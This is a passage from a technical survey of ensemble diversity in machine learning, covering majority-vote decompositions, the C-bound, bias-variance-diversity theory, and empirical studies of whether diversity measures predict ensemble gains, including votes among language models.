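| Objects | 7 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

At least two classifiers are right on 7 + 1 + 2 + 7 = 17 of the 30 objects, so the vote's error is 13/30, or 0.433. On ten of those 17 objects one of the three members is wrong, which gives a good diversity of 10/90 = 0.111. On the 13 objects that the vote gets wrong, exactly one member is right on each, which gives a bad diversity of 13/90 = 0.144. The members' average error is 0.400, and subtracting the good diversity and adding the bad gives the vote's error, 0.400 − 0.111 + 0.144 = 0.433.

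The average correlation between these classifiers is −0.065, so by the usual standard they are more diverse than independent voters. But the first two classifiers have a correlation of 0.44, while the third has correlations of −0.39 and −0.25 with them. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, found that the largest possible improvement requires the same negative dependence in every pair.

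(Kuncheva and Whitaker print an entropy measure of 0.1704 and a Kohavi-Wolpert variance of 0.7767 for this case. Their formulas give 0.767 and 0.170, so the two values appear to have been swapped, with a misprint in one digit. The variance cannot be larger than 0.25.)

### The same disagreement with a different result

The correct votes on the 30 objects can also be arranged so that voting helps. Suppose all three classifiers are right on three objects, exactly two are right on 22, exactly one is right on one, and none is right on the other four. These correct votes can be split evenly, so that each classifier is still right on 18 objects. The average disagreement is still 0.511, but the majority vote is now right on 25 objects instead of 17.

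| Three voters with 60% accuracy | Average disagreement | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Vote's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Pattern of failure | 0.400 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Independent | 0.480 | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.352 |
| Kuncheva and Whitaker's 30 objects | 0.511 | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.433 |
| The 30 objects rearranged | 0.511 | 0.244 | 0.011 | 0.167 |
| Pattern of success | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.100 |

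For three voters, good and bad diversity always add up to half the average disagreement, but the benefit of voting depends on the difference between them. Eight of Kuncheva and Whitaker's ten measures have the same value for both arrangements of the 30 objects. Q is slightly lower for the original arrangement, so by that measure the worse ensemble is more diverse. Only coincident failure diversity indicates more diversity in the better ensemble, with 0.83 against 0.72.

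The entropy measure also does not distinguish good diversity from bad when the number of voters is odd, because it is then a constant multiple of their sum. Kuncheva and Whitaker illustrated this with three classifiers, two always right and one always wrong. The entropy measure is 1, its maximum, and the vote is always right. If a copy of the bad classifier replaces one of the good ones, the measure is still 1 but the vote is always wrong. This replacement also lowers the mean accuracy from 2/3 to 1/3, but the two arrangements of the 30 objects show that the problem remains when every member's accuracy is fixed.

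Disagreement does guarantee a good vote when it is at its maximum. Tang and colleagues also studied the margin, which is the share of members that are right on an example minus the share that are wrong. For a fixed mean accuracy, spreading the wrong votes evenly across examples maximises both diversity and the smallest margin. If five voters have 60% accuracy and exactly two are wrong on every example, the majority is always right. Below maximum diversity the link is weaker, because diversity depends on all the examples, while the smallest margin depends only on the one with the most wrong votes. The maximum is also often unattainable. With three voters at 60% accuracy, for instance, every example would need 1.2 wrong votes.

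Brown and Kuncheva used their split to examine simulated ensembles of up to 1,001 linear classifiers on a checkerboard pattern. They drew the members from either a pool barely better than chance or a pool selected for higher accuracy. Ensembles from the weak pool improved more on their members' average error, but ensembles from the selected pool still had the lower final error. The balance of good and bad diversity varied widely among three-member ensembles, a few of which came close to the pattern of success, but it hardly varied among ensembles of 1,001 members.

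Developers cannot learn from the split how to build a better ensemble, because they have to know where the vote is right to calculate it. Brown and Kuncheva were reluctant to recommend using it directly in algorithms, but researchers still use it as an explanation. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies it to searches for new physics in particle collisions and warns that combining unsupervised models does not guarantee any gain.

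All these comparisons use the average member, but an ensemble can be more accurate than its average member and still less accurate than its best one. If three independent voters have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the majority vote is 79.2% accurate, which is above their mean of 70% but below the best voter's 90%. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), an audit of ensembles of language models, therefore measures the gain over the best member.

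### The C-bound

Without knowing where the members' mistakes fall, one can still limit how bad the vote can be. Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues (2006), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote*, derived such a limit from the mean error and the disagreement. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, call it the C-bound:

R(B) ≤ 1 − (1 − 2R(G))² / (1 − 2d), provided that R(G) < 1/2

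- R(B) is the error of the majority vote, in which members may have different weights. A tie counts as an error.
- R(G) is the weighted mean error of the members. It is also the error of a "Gibbs classifier", which picks one member at random for each example.
- d is the probability that two randomly drawn members give different labels. The draw can pick the same member twice, so for three equally weighted members d is only two thirds of the average pairwise disagreement.

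The proof is based on the share of members that are wrong on an example. The mean of this share over all examples is R(G), and the vote fails on an example when the share reaches 1/2. A variable with a small variance is rarely far from its mean, and the one-sided Chebyshev inequality uses this to give an upper bound on how often the share reaches 1/2. For a given mean error, more disagreement means a smaller variance and therefore a smaller upper bound. The same approach using only the mean gives the older result that the vote's error is at most 2R(G).

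For three independent voters, each with 60% accuracy, R(G) is 0.4 and d is 0.32, so the C-bound is 1 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.889. This is a poor guarantee, since the actual error is 0.352 and the older rule gives 0.8. The C-bound improves on the older rule only if d is larger than R(G). With 101 such voters, d rises to 0.475 and the C-bound falls to 0.19, while the older rule still gives 0.8 and the actual error is about 0.02.

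The bound holds for any weights and any dependence between the members. It can approach zero even if every member is only slightly better than chance, as long as there are enough of them and their errors are uncorrelated. Lacasse and colleagues also point out that the mean and variance alone cannot give a tighter bound.

However, a lower C-bound does not imply a lower error. The C-bound is 0.874 for both arrangements of the 30 objects, although their errors are 0.433 and 0.167. Replacing three identical voters with the pattern of failure reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.17 and the C-bound from 0.96 to 0.91, but raises the vote's error from 0.40 to 0.60. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) applies the same inequality to a vote among several roles, but the inequality does not support its conclusion that reducing positive correlation improves the vote's accuracy.

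The bound also doesn't imply that members who disagree more are individually better. Accuracy limits disagreement here too. Germain and colleagues show that d is at most 2R(G)(1 − R(G)), so d can reach 0.32 only if the members' mean error is at least 20%.

Applying the bound to new data is also difficult, because R(G) and d must describe all the examples that could occur, not just a sample. Lacasse and colleagues boosted simple classifiers on a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms and calculated limits that allowed for sampling error. After eight rounds of boosting, these limits got worse, although the true value of the C-bound kept falling. Boosting tends to push d close to 1/2, where the denominator is almost zero, so a small uncertainty in the estimates has a large effect on the bound. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) notes that most analyses of this kind still do not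 directly control the generalisation gap of the vote.

Germain and colleagues also turned the C-bound into a learning method, MinCq, which chooses the members' weights to make the bound small. MinCq considers mean error and disagreement together rather than simply maximising disagreement. It was competitive with AdaBoost, a standard boosting method.

### Bias, variance and diversity

The ambiguity decomposition describes an ensemble whose members are already trained. Wood and colleagues extended it to the question of what happens on average over many possible training sets:

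expected ensemble error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make. Bias is the error of a model's central prediction, which for squared error is its average prediction over training sets. Variance is how far the model's predictions scatter around that central prediction when the training set changes. Diversity is the expected spread of the members' predictions around the ensemble's prediction.

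Suppose the true value is always 10, so there is no noise. Two models each predict 9 or 13 with equal probability, depending on their training samples. Their average prediction is 11, so the bias is 1² = 1, and each prediction is 2 away from 11, so the variance is 4. If the samples are independent, the models differ half the time, and the diversity is 2. The ensemble's expected error is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3. If both models always used the same sample, the diversity would be 0 and the error 5. If they always erred in opposite directions, the diversity would be 4 and the error 1.

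Only the diversity changes in these three cases, so more of it always lowers the ensemble's error. If the models become less stable and predict 7 or 15, their bias is still 1, but their variance rises to 16 and, with independent samples, their diversity rises to 8. The ensemble's error is then 1 + 16 − 8 = 9, which is three times as high as before even though diversity has quadrupled.

Wood and colleagues prove that when an ensemble's members are all the same type of model, their diversity cannot exceed their average variance. Diversity can cancel this variance but not the bias that the members share. Making the members more erratic adds variance, and averaging then removes at most the amount added. Mixing different types of model can reduce error in another way, because the ensemble's bias can then be lower than the average bias of its members.

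Diversity can change alone or along with bias and variance, depending on what the developer adjusts. Wood and colleagues trained ensembles of regression trees on Californian housing data. When they added more trees of the same depth, bias and variance stayed constant, and the growing diversity accounted for the whole improvement. When they kept ten trees and made them deeper, bias, variance and diversity all changed. They also compared ensembles of small and larger neural networks on handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the larger ones had so much less bias and variance that their ensemble had the lower error.

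The exact formula requires a particular combination rule for each type of error. For squared error, the rule is the ordinary average. For cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the true class a low probability, it is the normalised geometric mean of the predicted probabilities. Developers often take the ordinary average of the probabilities instead. The ensemble's cross-entropy still cannot exceed the mean cross-entropy of its members, but the term that accounts for the gain then depends on the true label.

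Majority votes have no such formula with a diversity term that doesn't depend on the labels. Wood and colleagues define a "diversity-effect" as the members' average probability of error minus the vote's probability of error. With two classes, this equals good diversity minus bad diversity, and it is −0.033 for the original 30 objects. Because the diversity-effect is defined as the improvement from voting, it can't be used to predict that improvement.

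The diversity-effect helps explain why one method overtakes another. On handwritten digits, small random forests, whose trees choose among random subsets of the features, were less accurate than bagged ensembles with the same number of trees. The forests' individual trees were much more variable. As Wood and colleagues added trees, the forests' diversity-effect grew enough to compensate, and the forests became more accurate than the bagged ensembles.

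## Whether measured diversity predicts the accuracy of an ensemble

Researchers have tested diversity measures against three outcomes: the accuracy of the vote, its gain over the average member and its gain over the best member. The two gains can have opposite signs, since a vote can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one. If every member of every ensemble is equally accurate, the choice of outcome makes no difference, because both gains then equal the vote's accuracy minus the same constant.

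### Kuncheva and Whitaker's four experiments

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested their ten measures on four kinds of team, two artificial and two trained on data.

For the first experiment, they generated marks for right and wrong instead of training classifiers. Each team had three, five or nine members, all about 60% or all about 70% accurate on 1,000 objects. For each of these six combinations, they generated 315 teams, aiming for the same Q in every pair within a team and varying the target from −1 to 1. They then kept at most ten teams for each interval of 0.1 in Q, so that low and high values were about equally common. Rank correlation compares two orderings and is 1 when they match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The rank correlation between diversity and the vote's gain over the best member was 0.94 to 0.99 in absolute value. For the gain over the members' mean accuracy, it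 was 0.97 to 0.99.

The design made a correlation more likely. Kuncheva and Whitaker warned that if they had generated the marks at random, Q would have clustered around zero and the correlation might not have appeared.

The second experiment removed the requirement that all pairs be equally dependent. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed every way in which three classifiers can each be right on 18 of 30 objects, which gives 563 teams if the order of the members doesn't matter. The correlation with the vote's accuracy fell to 0.51 for Q and 0.52 for eight other measures. Coincident failure diversity had the highest correlation, at 0.74.

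The third used real data on 569 breast tumours, either benign or malignant. Kuncheva and Whitaker divided ten features of each tumour among three simple classifiers, in groups of four, four and two or of four, three and three. They tried every division with two types of classifier, which produced 14,700 teams. On the half of the data not used for training, no diversity measure correlated above 0.38 with the majority vote's gain over the best member. For seven other ways of combining the outputs, the correlations were only slightly higher, with a maximum of 0.47.

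Two of the ten measures, double fault and difficulty, had the opposite relationship to improvement from the one expected. Higher values indicate less diversity, yet teams with higher values tended to gain more over their best member. This is probably because both measures are high when the members are weak, so there are more mistakes for voting to correct.

In their last experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker built teams of nine classifiers. Some teams used bagged linear classifiers, some used bagged neural networks, and others used "weak classifiers", linear rules with random coefficients that only had to be more accurate than always guessing the most common class. They built 500 teams of each kind on a set of speech sounds and another 500 on an artificial set of points. The average correlation between diversity and team accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.30.

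| Experiment | Teams | Outcome | Rank correlation with diversity, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with uniform dependence | 315 generated in each of six settings | gain over the best member | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| The same | the same | gain over the mean member | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| All teams with 60% accuracy on 30 objects | 563 | accuracy of the vote | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Breast tumours | 14,700 | gain over the best member | 0.17 to 0.38 |
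| Bagging and weak classifiers | 500 in each of six settings | accuracy of the team | 0.08 to 0.30 on average |

One of the exceptions was the double fault, which had a correlation of −0.95 with the majority vote's accuracy for bagged neural networks on the speech sounds. But the double fault equals the mean error minus half the disagreement, so it partly measures the accuracy of the individual classifiers and could predict the vote's accuracy well without capturing anything useful about diversity.

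Kuncheva and Whitaker also found little or no relation between Q and the members' mean accuracy, contrary to the trade-off in Dietterich's kappa-error diagrams. They suggested that averaging over a whole team might hide a pattern that is visible in pairs of members. Among teams with similar mean accuracy, those with a lower Q were not noticeably more likely to benefit from voting. They still thought it was right to aim for diverse classifiers, but doubted that any existing measure was of practical use in achieving this.

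### Why the relation fades

For three voters, simple counting explains much of the decline. An example on which exactly two members are wrong counts as a double fault for one of the three pairs. An example on which all three are wrong counts for all three pairs. Three times the average double fault therefore counts the unanimous failures three times, and subtracting two of these leaves the vote's error:

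vote's error = 3 × double fault − 2 × unanimous failures

Replacing the double fault by the mean error minus half the disagreement gives

vote's error = 3 × mean error − 1.5 × disagreement − 2 × unanimous failures

The last term does not depend on pairwise diversity, and it accounts for the whole difference between the two arrangements of Kuncheva and Whitaker's 30 objects. The original arrangement has no objects that every classifier gets wrong. The rearranged version has four, and because no correct votes are wasted on them, the vote's error falls from 0.433 to 0.167.

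Kuncheva and Whitaker blamed the weaker correlations in the second experiment on unequal dependence between pairs, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose three classifiers label 90 objects, and exactly one of them is wrong on 30 objects, exactly two on 39 and none on 21. If these mistakes are divided evenly, every pair has the same dependence, but the vote's error is still 0.433. The mistakes in the rearranged version can also be divided evenly, and the vote's error is still 0.167. The generator in the first experiment must rarely have produced such contrasts.

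Very high disagreement guarantees a benefit. The formula implies that if the disagreement among three voters exceeds 4/3 of their mean error, the vote is more accurate than the average member, however the mistakes are otherwise distributed. At 60% accuracy this threshold is 0.533, while independent voters have a disagreement of 0.48. Kuncheva and Whitaker found a similar threshold for every diversity measure across the 563 teams they listed. But the mistakes of trained classifiers are usually positively correlated, which keeps their disagreement below the threshold.

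Real members also differ in accuracy. According to the formula, an extra 0.10 of disagreement lowers the vote's error by 0.15, but a rise of only 0.05 in the mean error cancels this. The effects to be predicted may also be tiny. In the tumour experiment, the vote's accuracy was always within about six points of the best member's, and with about 285 tumours in the test half, each one accounted for 0.35 points of accuracy.

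### What the margin theorems prove

Tang and colleagues looked for a theoretical link between diversity and accuracy on new data. Their argument uses the voting margin, which is the share of members that classify an example correctly minus the share that classify it wrongly. If the members' mean accuracy is P, the average margin is 2P − 1, and the smallest margin cannot be larger than the average. With a mean accuracy of 70%, the smallest margin is at most 0.4. It reaches this limit only when the same number of members are wrong on every example, which is also the condition that maximises diversity.

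This equivalence requires a fixed mean accuracy and an attainable maximum diversity. Tang and colleagues extended it to members with fixed unequal weights. To link margins to error on new data, they relied on earlier theorems showing that larger training margins lower an upper bound on the test error. Lowering this bound does not ensure a lower error. They also noted that maximising an ensemble's smallest margin can make it overfit when labels are noisy, and that none of the six measures includes a penalty for overfitting.

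To see what happens below maximum diversity, they generated 10,000 random tables of right and wrong answers with a mean accuracy of 70%. The smallest margin was positively correlated with diversity, but it was often lower in a more diverse table than in a less diverse one.

They then tried to build good ensembles from diversity alone. For each of 11 two-class datasets, they trained 300 support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. They started each ensemble with the one that had the lowest training error and added another 149 one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increased diversity on the training data. They then compared the accuracy of the ensemble's vote on new data with that of a single classifier of the same type.

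| Dataset | Error when selecting by disagreement | Error when selecting by double fault | Error of a single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 26.2% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Waveform | 18.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| Breast cancer | 25.8% | 25.4% | 26.8% |
| Thyroid | 7.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Tang and colleagues counted only breast cancer and thyroid as successes. On these datasets, the best of the six measures reduced the error by 1.5 and 0.4 points respectively, much less than the typical variation between random splits of the data. The experiment is a demanding test because they did not use accuracy after the first choice. This also explains why the double-fault measure, which includes the members' errors, usually did better than disagreement.

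*When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?* (Bian and Chen, 2019) gives two theorems for votes between two classes. In the first, the vote's error equals the mean member error minus a diversity term, which is good diversity minus bad diversity. Like Wood and colleagues' diversity-effect, this term is the vote's gain over the mean member, so it cannot predict that gain.

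Bian and Chen's second theorem, which is about new data, starts from Herbrich and Graepel's upper bound on a vote's test error, which depends on the vote's smallest training margin. They kept the main term of this bound and replaced the margin with the diversity on the example where the margin is smallest. The bound assumes that some weighting of the members labels all data correctly, that the vote makes no mistakes on the training data, and that its smallest margin exceeds a set minimum. Bian and Chen also allowed for some noise in the labels. They concluded that more diversity reduces the error only in certain ranges, all of them on examples that the vote gets wrong.

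The borrowed bound does not support this conclusion. If the vote is wrong on a training example, the margin is negative, so the bound's conditions are not met. Bian and Chen's formula still gives a value because it squares the margin. For such an example, the diversity term is minus the share of members that are right, so it is −2/7 if five of seven members are wrong. If a sixth is also wrong, the term rises to −1/7, and with the settings that Bian and Chen plotted, the formula's result improves. When the conditions hold, more diversity of this kind on the example with the smallest margin means a smaller margin and a worse bound.

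### Deep networks trained to disagree

By the early 2020s, most ensembles of deep networks were retrained copies of the same network, with no special effort to make them differ. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether more diversity would improve performance. They trained 574 ensembles of three or four image classifiers, using four training terms that could reward or penalise differences between the members' predictions. The ensembles averaged their members' probabilities instead of taking a majority vote, and the main outcome was the accuracy of the combined prediction.

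The effect of rewarding diversity depended on the size of the networks. The reward improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks trained in the usual way was 71.5% accurate. A moderate reward for diversity reduced this to 71.1%, and a strong one reduced it to 70.2%.

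Penalising diversity had the opposite pattern. It harmed 56% of small-network ensembles, while 74% of large-network ensembles did as well as before or better.

Abe and colleagues attributed the difference to predictions that are already correct and confident. If four networks all give the right class a probability near 1, they can differ more only if at least one becomes less confident or changes its answer. A training term cannot target future mistakes, because nobody knows in advance which predictions will be wrong. Most of the test images on which the networks disagreed more were ones that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. Small networks make fewer confident, correct predictions, so they have fewer to lose. Large networks that predicted numbers could benefit from diversity, since one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

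They also examined diversity that did not require weaker members. They built more than 1,000 ensembles of networks with similar performance but different designs, using 31 designs for one image dataset and 92 for ImageNet. When the members' average quality was the same, mixing designs usually helped slightly. But the best ensembles combined the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions, so choosing the most diverse ensemble would have meant choosing a worse one.

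*When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) compared diversity with accuracy by dividing the members' disagreement rate by their mean error. It measured the ensemble's relative gain as the share of this mean error that voting removes, which cannot exceed the disagreement-error ratio. If members disagree on 8% of examples and have a mean error of 32%, the ratio is 0.25, so voting can remove at most a quarter of the error. With the same disagreement and a mean error of 5%, the ratio is 1.6, which sets no useful limit because voting cannot remove more than all of the error.

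For K classes, the paper also guarantees an improvement when the ratio is at least (3K − 4)/(2K − 2), which is 1 for two classes, 1.25 for three and 1.44 for ten. The guarantee also requires a condition called competence, which excludes ensembles in which a narrow majority of members is often wrong. The ratio is more informative than disagreement alone, but computing it requires the members' mean error.

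### Controlling for ability in votes among language models

Two studies from July 2026 examined these questions in language models, which often make the same mistakes. Both measured an ensemble's gain over its best member, the hardest of the three outcomes to improve.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* covers MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and MuSiQue (questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs). The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A revision in November 2026 replaced the original TruthfulQA results because the correct answer had always been option A.

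For each benchmark, the study formed every possible group of three models. In every group, at least one other member correctly answered a question that the best member got wrong. Combining the models could therefore always have improved on the best member's accuracy, but voting rarely achieved this improvement.

| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Groups of three | Groups in which the vote beat the best member | Average gain over the best member |
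|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30 | 453 | 4,060 | 9.95% | −3.7 points |
| TruthfulQA | 22 | 400 | 1,540 | 4.68% | −2.7 points |
| MuSiQue | 20 | 578 | 1,140 | 0.61% | −7.1 points |

The two weaker members overruled a correct answer from the best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one. Developers may not know in advance which model is best, so the study also used half of the questions to choose the best model and the other half to measure the gain from voting. Voting then beat the chosen model more often, in 16%, 13% and 3% of groups, partly because the chosen model was not always the best on the second half.

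The MuSiQue figures are an optimistic diagnostic because a group passes a question when at least two members answer correctly, even in different words. When the study instead counted votes for identical answers, only three of the 1,140 groups beat their best member.

The audit compared the gain with five measures. Besides disagreement on correctness and the double fault, these were:

- strict diversity, the share of questions on which at least one of two models is wrong
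- Jaccard similarity, the double fault divided by strict diversity
- focal diversity, which is high when few other members fail on the questions that a given member gets wrong.

Without adjustment, groups with more disagreement gained less. The adjusted figures are partial rank correlations. The study ranked all groups by gain, diversity, their best member's accuracy, and their members' mean accuracy. It then predicted the gain and diversity ranks from the two accuracy ranks with linear fits, subtracted the predictions, and correlated the remainders.

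| Measure | Unadjusted: MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA, MuSiQue | Adjusted: MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | −0.69, −0.62, −0.59 | 0.29, 0.25, −0.13 |
| Double fault | −0.48, −0.30, −0.18 | −0.40, −0.52, −0.18 |
| Strict diversity | −0.68, −0.57, −0.43 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.01 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.52, 0.54, 0.52 | −0.21, −0.18, 0.16 |
| Focal diversity | −0.49, −0.50, −0.60 | 0.11, 0.09, −0.34 |

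The unadjusted figures compare groups of unequal strength, such as a group of three strong models that rarely disagree and a group of one strong and two weak models that often do. The second group is more diverse and does worse relative to its best member, but mainly because the weak models can outvote the strong one. The adjusted figures compare groups with similar best-member accuracy and similar mean accuracy. Among these groups, more disagreement goes with a larger gain on the two multiple-choice benchmarks.

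A supposed diversity measure can closely follow the models' ability. Strict diversity, for example, equals twice the mean error minus the double fault, which for models X and Y is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Its correlation with the mean error was between 0.97 and 0.99, so choosing the group with the highest strict diversity would mostly mean choosing the worst models.

The negative adjusted correlations for the double fault partly follow from arithmetic. In a group of three, the vote's error is three times the double fault minus twice the unanimous failures, so a higher double fault must reduce the gain unless unanimous failures rise enough to compensate. Controlling for all three members' accuracies shrank the correlations to −0.28, −0.20 and −0.07. The last was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the TruthfulQA figure changed noticeably depending on how unreadable or unfinished answers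 were treated.

A prediction test gave a similar result. The study measured accuracy and diversity on half of the questions, fitted a simple formula for the gain on the same half, and tested the formula on the other half. The best and mean accuracies alone explained 39% to 59% of the variation in gain. Adding a diversity measure raised this by at most six percentage points. Once the formula included all three accuracies, no diversity measure improved it by more than 0.1 percentage points.

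These results come from existing models and do not show what would happen if developers deliberately changed how models fail. The audit cites D-FUSEr, a 2026 training method that improved majority votes by changing the distribution of wrong answers. The groups also overlap heavily, so the 4,060 groups on MMLU-Pro amount to far fewer than 4,060 independent tests.

### A proposed law for pairs of models

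Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, asked when a weaker language model can improve a stronger one. A vote between two single answers cannot do this, but Ali had each model answer every question 24 times and gave each of the weaker model's answers two thirds the weight of the stronger model's, a 40:60 split of the vote. Suppose the stronger model is right 11 times and gives the same wrong answer 13 times, while the weaker model is right 20 times and gives that wrong answer four times. The right answer wins by 24.3 (11 + 13.3) to 15.7 (13 + 2.7).

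The law begins with two groups of questions. On "rescue" questions only the weaker model is right, and on "damage" questions only the stronger one is. If r and d are their shares of all questions, then d − r is exactly the gap between the two models' accuracies. Let α be the share of rescue questions that the combined vote gets right, and γ the share of damage questions that it gets wrong. Apart from rare changes on questions where both models are right or both are wrong,

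gain over the better model ≈ αr − γd = (α − γ)r − γ × accuracy gap

Ali then expressed r through the models' dependence. The ordinary correlation ρ cannot reach 1 if the models have different accuracies, so Ali divided it by the highest value that their accuracies allow. If p and q are the accuracies of the stronger and weaker model,

r = q(1 − p)(1 − adjusted correlation)

Models X and Y have accuracies of 80% and 70%. Their correlation is 0.22 and the maximum possible at those accuracies is 0.76, so the adjusted correlation is 0.22 / 0.76 = 0.29. The formula then gives r = 0.7 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.29) = 0.10, which matches the ten examples out of 100 on which only Y is right.

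To turn this into a prediction, Ali estimated α and γ from 45 pairs of ten open-weight models on 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. On average, the vote got 33.8% of rescue questions right and 16.5% of damage questions wrong. The predicted gain for X and Y is therefore 0.338 × 10 − 0.165 × 20, or about 0.1 points. Two models that are each 75% accurate could have the same disagreement and double fault as X and Y, but 15 rescue and 15 damage questions out of 100. Their predicted gain would be 2.6 points. The predictions differ only because of the accuracy gap between X and Y, which disagreement does not measure.

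Ali applied the same rates, without refitting, to 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond and to 98 digital forensics tasks, where models had to investigate disk images and network recordings. The table shows rank correlations with the actual gain over the better model.

| Predictor | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali's formula | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Rescue share r | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
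| Accuracy gap | −0.77 | −0.42 | −0.80 |
| Adjusted correlation | −0.85 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Unadjusted correlation | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The formula was the most consistent predictor, though not always the best. It ranked pairs better than it predicted the size of their gains. On GPQA Diamond its typical error was 1.9 points, slightly worse than the 1.7 points from predicting no gain for any pair. The forensic results are less certain, because the 98 tasks come from only five cases and the grading merged all correct answers into one, which a real vote could not do.

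Combining two models' votes did not help most pairs. The combined vote beat the better model for 20 of 45 pairs on SuperGPQA, 11 on GPQA Diamond and seven on the forensic tasks, where pairs lost 3.5 points on average. Giving the weaker model less weight sometimes helped. The two strongest models on the forensic tasks lost 0.5 points at a 40:60 weighting but gained 1.5 when the second model's answers counted for between a twelfth and a sixth as much as the first's. That gain came from only two questions.

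### Whether the two studies conflict

Ali's results do not show how much the dependence between models adds to a prediction based on their accuracies. Ali reports good predictions from a formula that includes the adjusted correlation, but compares the formula with one quantity at a time, not with the best prediction from both accuracies together. The accuracy gap alone gave rank correlations within 0.04 to 0.09 of the formula's. Ali's results therefore need not conflict with the audit, which found that diversity measures added almost nothing to predictions that already used every member's accuracy.

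The studies also used different kinds of vote. When three models give one answer each, an answer needs a majority of the models to win, whereas repeated answers allow a confident weaker model to outvote an uncertain stronger one. The audit did not test Ali's adjusted correlation either. Where the findings overlap, they agree that unadjusted measures do not reliably predict the gain over the best member, and that voting is usually harmful when members differ greatly in ability. Ali has published all the individual votes, so other researchers could settle whether adding the adjusted correlation improves a prediction based on accuracy alone for these pairs.

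Someone with labelled questions and repeated answers may not need a diversity measure. Ali calculated the vote's gain directly from two answers per model, and the resulting ranking of SuperGPQA pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from all 24 answers. With the same data, the formula reached 0.73. But the formula also reached 0.73 with a single answer per model, where the direct calculation fails because the stronger model always wins a 40:60 vote and there is no gain to measure.

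## The claim that a model with low diversity generalises poorly

Disagreement requires at least two classifiers, but Huang and colleagues proposed a diversity score for rating how well individual models generalise, first in a preprint in September 2024 and then in an article in *Scientific Reports* in March 2025. Their metric combines the model's error with a score that uses kappa. The preprint and the article define kappa differently and interpret it in opposite directions.

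The argument has the same form in both papers: kappa measures diversity, and a model that generalises well can cope with highly diverse data, so kappa shows how well a model generalises.

Both versions shift the meaning of "diversity" by introducing kappa as a measure of "the diversity of test data" but then treating its value as a property of the model. Neither definition of kappa measures how varied the pictures are. A perfect and fully confident classifier would have the same kappa on 1,000 nearly identical photographs of 50 objects as on 1,000 very different photographs of the same objects in the same proportions.

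The middle step is reasonable, but it concerns performance on data whose variety someone has measured separately. To apply it, a researcher would vary the data and record the error. Huang and colleagues do part of this by adding noise and unfamiliar classes to their test images, and they don't need kappa for it.

### The testbed and the trade-off point

Huang and colleagues tested 13 pretrained image networks. Five were versions of CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and had between 38 and 420 million weights. Eight were versions of EfficientNet, a compact image classifier, and had between 5 and 66 million. The researchers trained a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, on top of each network. A linear classifier cannot learn complicated patterns itself, so it does well only if the network's internal description of the images already separates the classes.

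The images came from CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs in 100 classes, and from 100 randomly chosen classes of ImageNet, which has larger photographs. For each dataset, Huang and colleagues used 50 classes for training and kept the other 50 for tests with unseen classes. They then varied three conditions:

- noise, measured by the structural similarity between the altered and original images, which is 1 for identical images and falls as noise increases
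- the share of unseen classes in the test data
- the size of the model, measured by its number of weights.

For each combination of conditions, they calculated an error and a kappa for every class. They summarised each set of values by its mean, standard deviation and 10th percentile, which gave six numbers in total. The "trade-off point" is the combination of conditions that makes the sum of these numbers small while allowing as much noise, as many unseen classes and as small a model as possible. In the article, the quantity to minimise is

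three summaries of error + three summaries of (1 − kappa) + λ × penalty

The penalty grows as the test becomes easier or the model becomes larger, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The article does not give the value of λ or the scale it uses to compare millions of weights with a noise level between 0 and 1. Changing either could move the trade-off point.

The table shows the published trade-off points. The diversity score is kappa in the preprint and 1 − kappa in the article, so lower values are meant to be better in both.

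| Version and dataset | Family | Error | Diversity score | Similarity to original images | Unseen classes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, ImageNet | CLIP | 0.364 | 0.087 | 0.779 | 17.5% | 167 million |
| | EfficientNet | 0.206 | 0.075 | 0.891 | 10.6% | 23 million |
| Preprint, CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 0.852 | 0.164 | 0.824 | 22.8% | 56 million |
| | EfficientNet | 0.902 | 0.139 | 0.976 | 16.6% | 43 million |
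| Article, ImageNet | CLIP | 0.279 | 0.276 | 0.874 | 28.5% | 116 million |
| | EfficientNet | 0.284 | 0.280 | 0.805 | 29.5% | 20 million |
| Article, CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 0.657 | 0.668 | 0.949 | 18.2% | 163 million |
| | EfficientNet | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.937 | 25.8% | 22 million |

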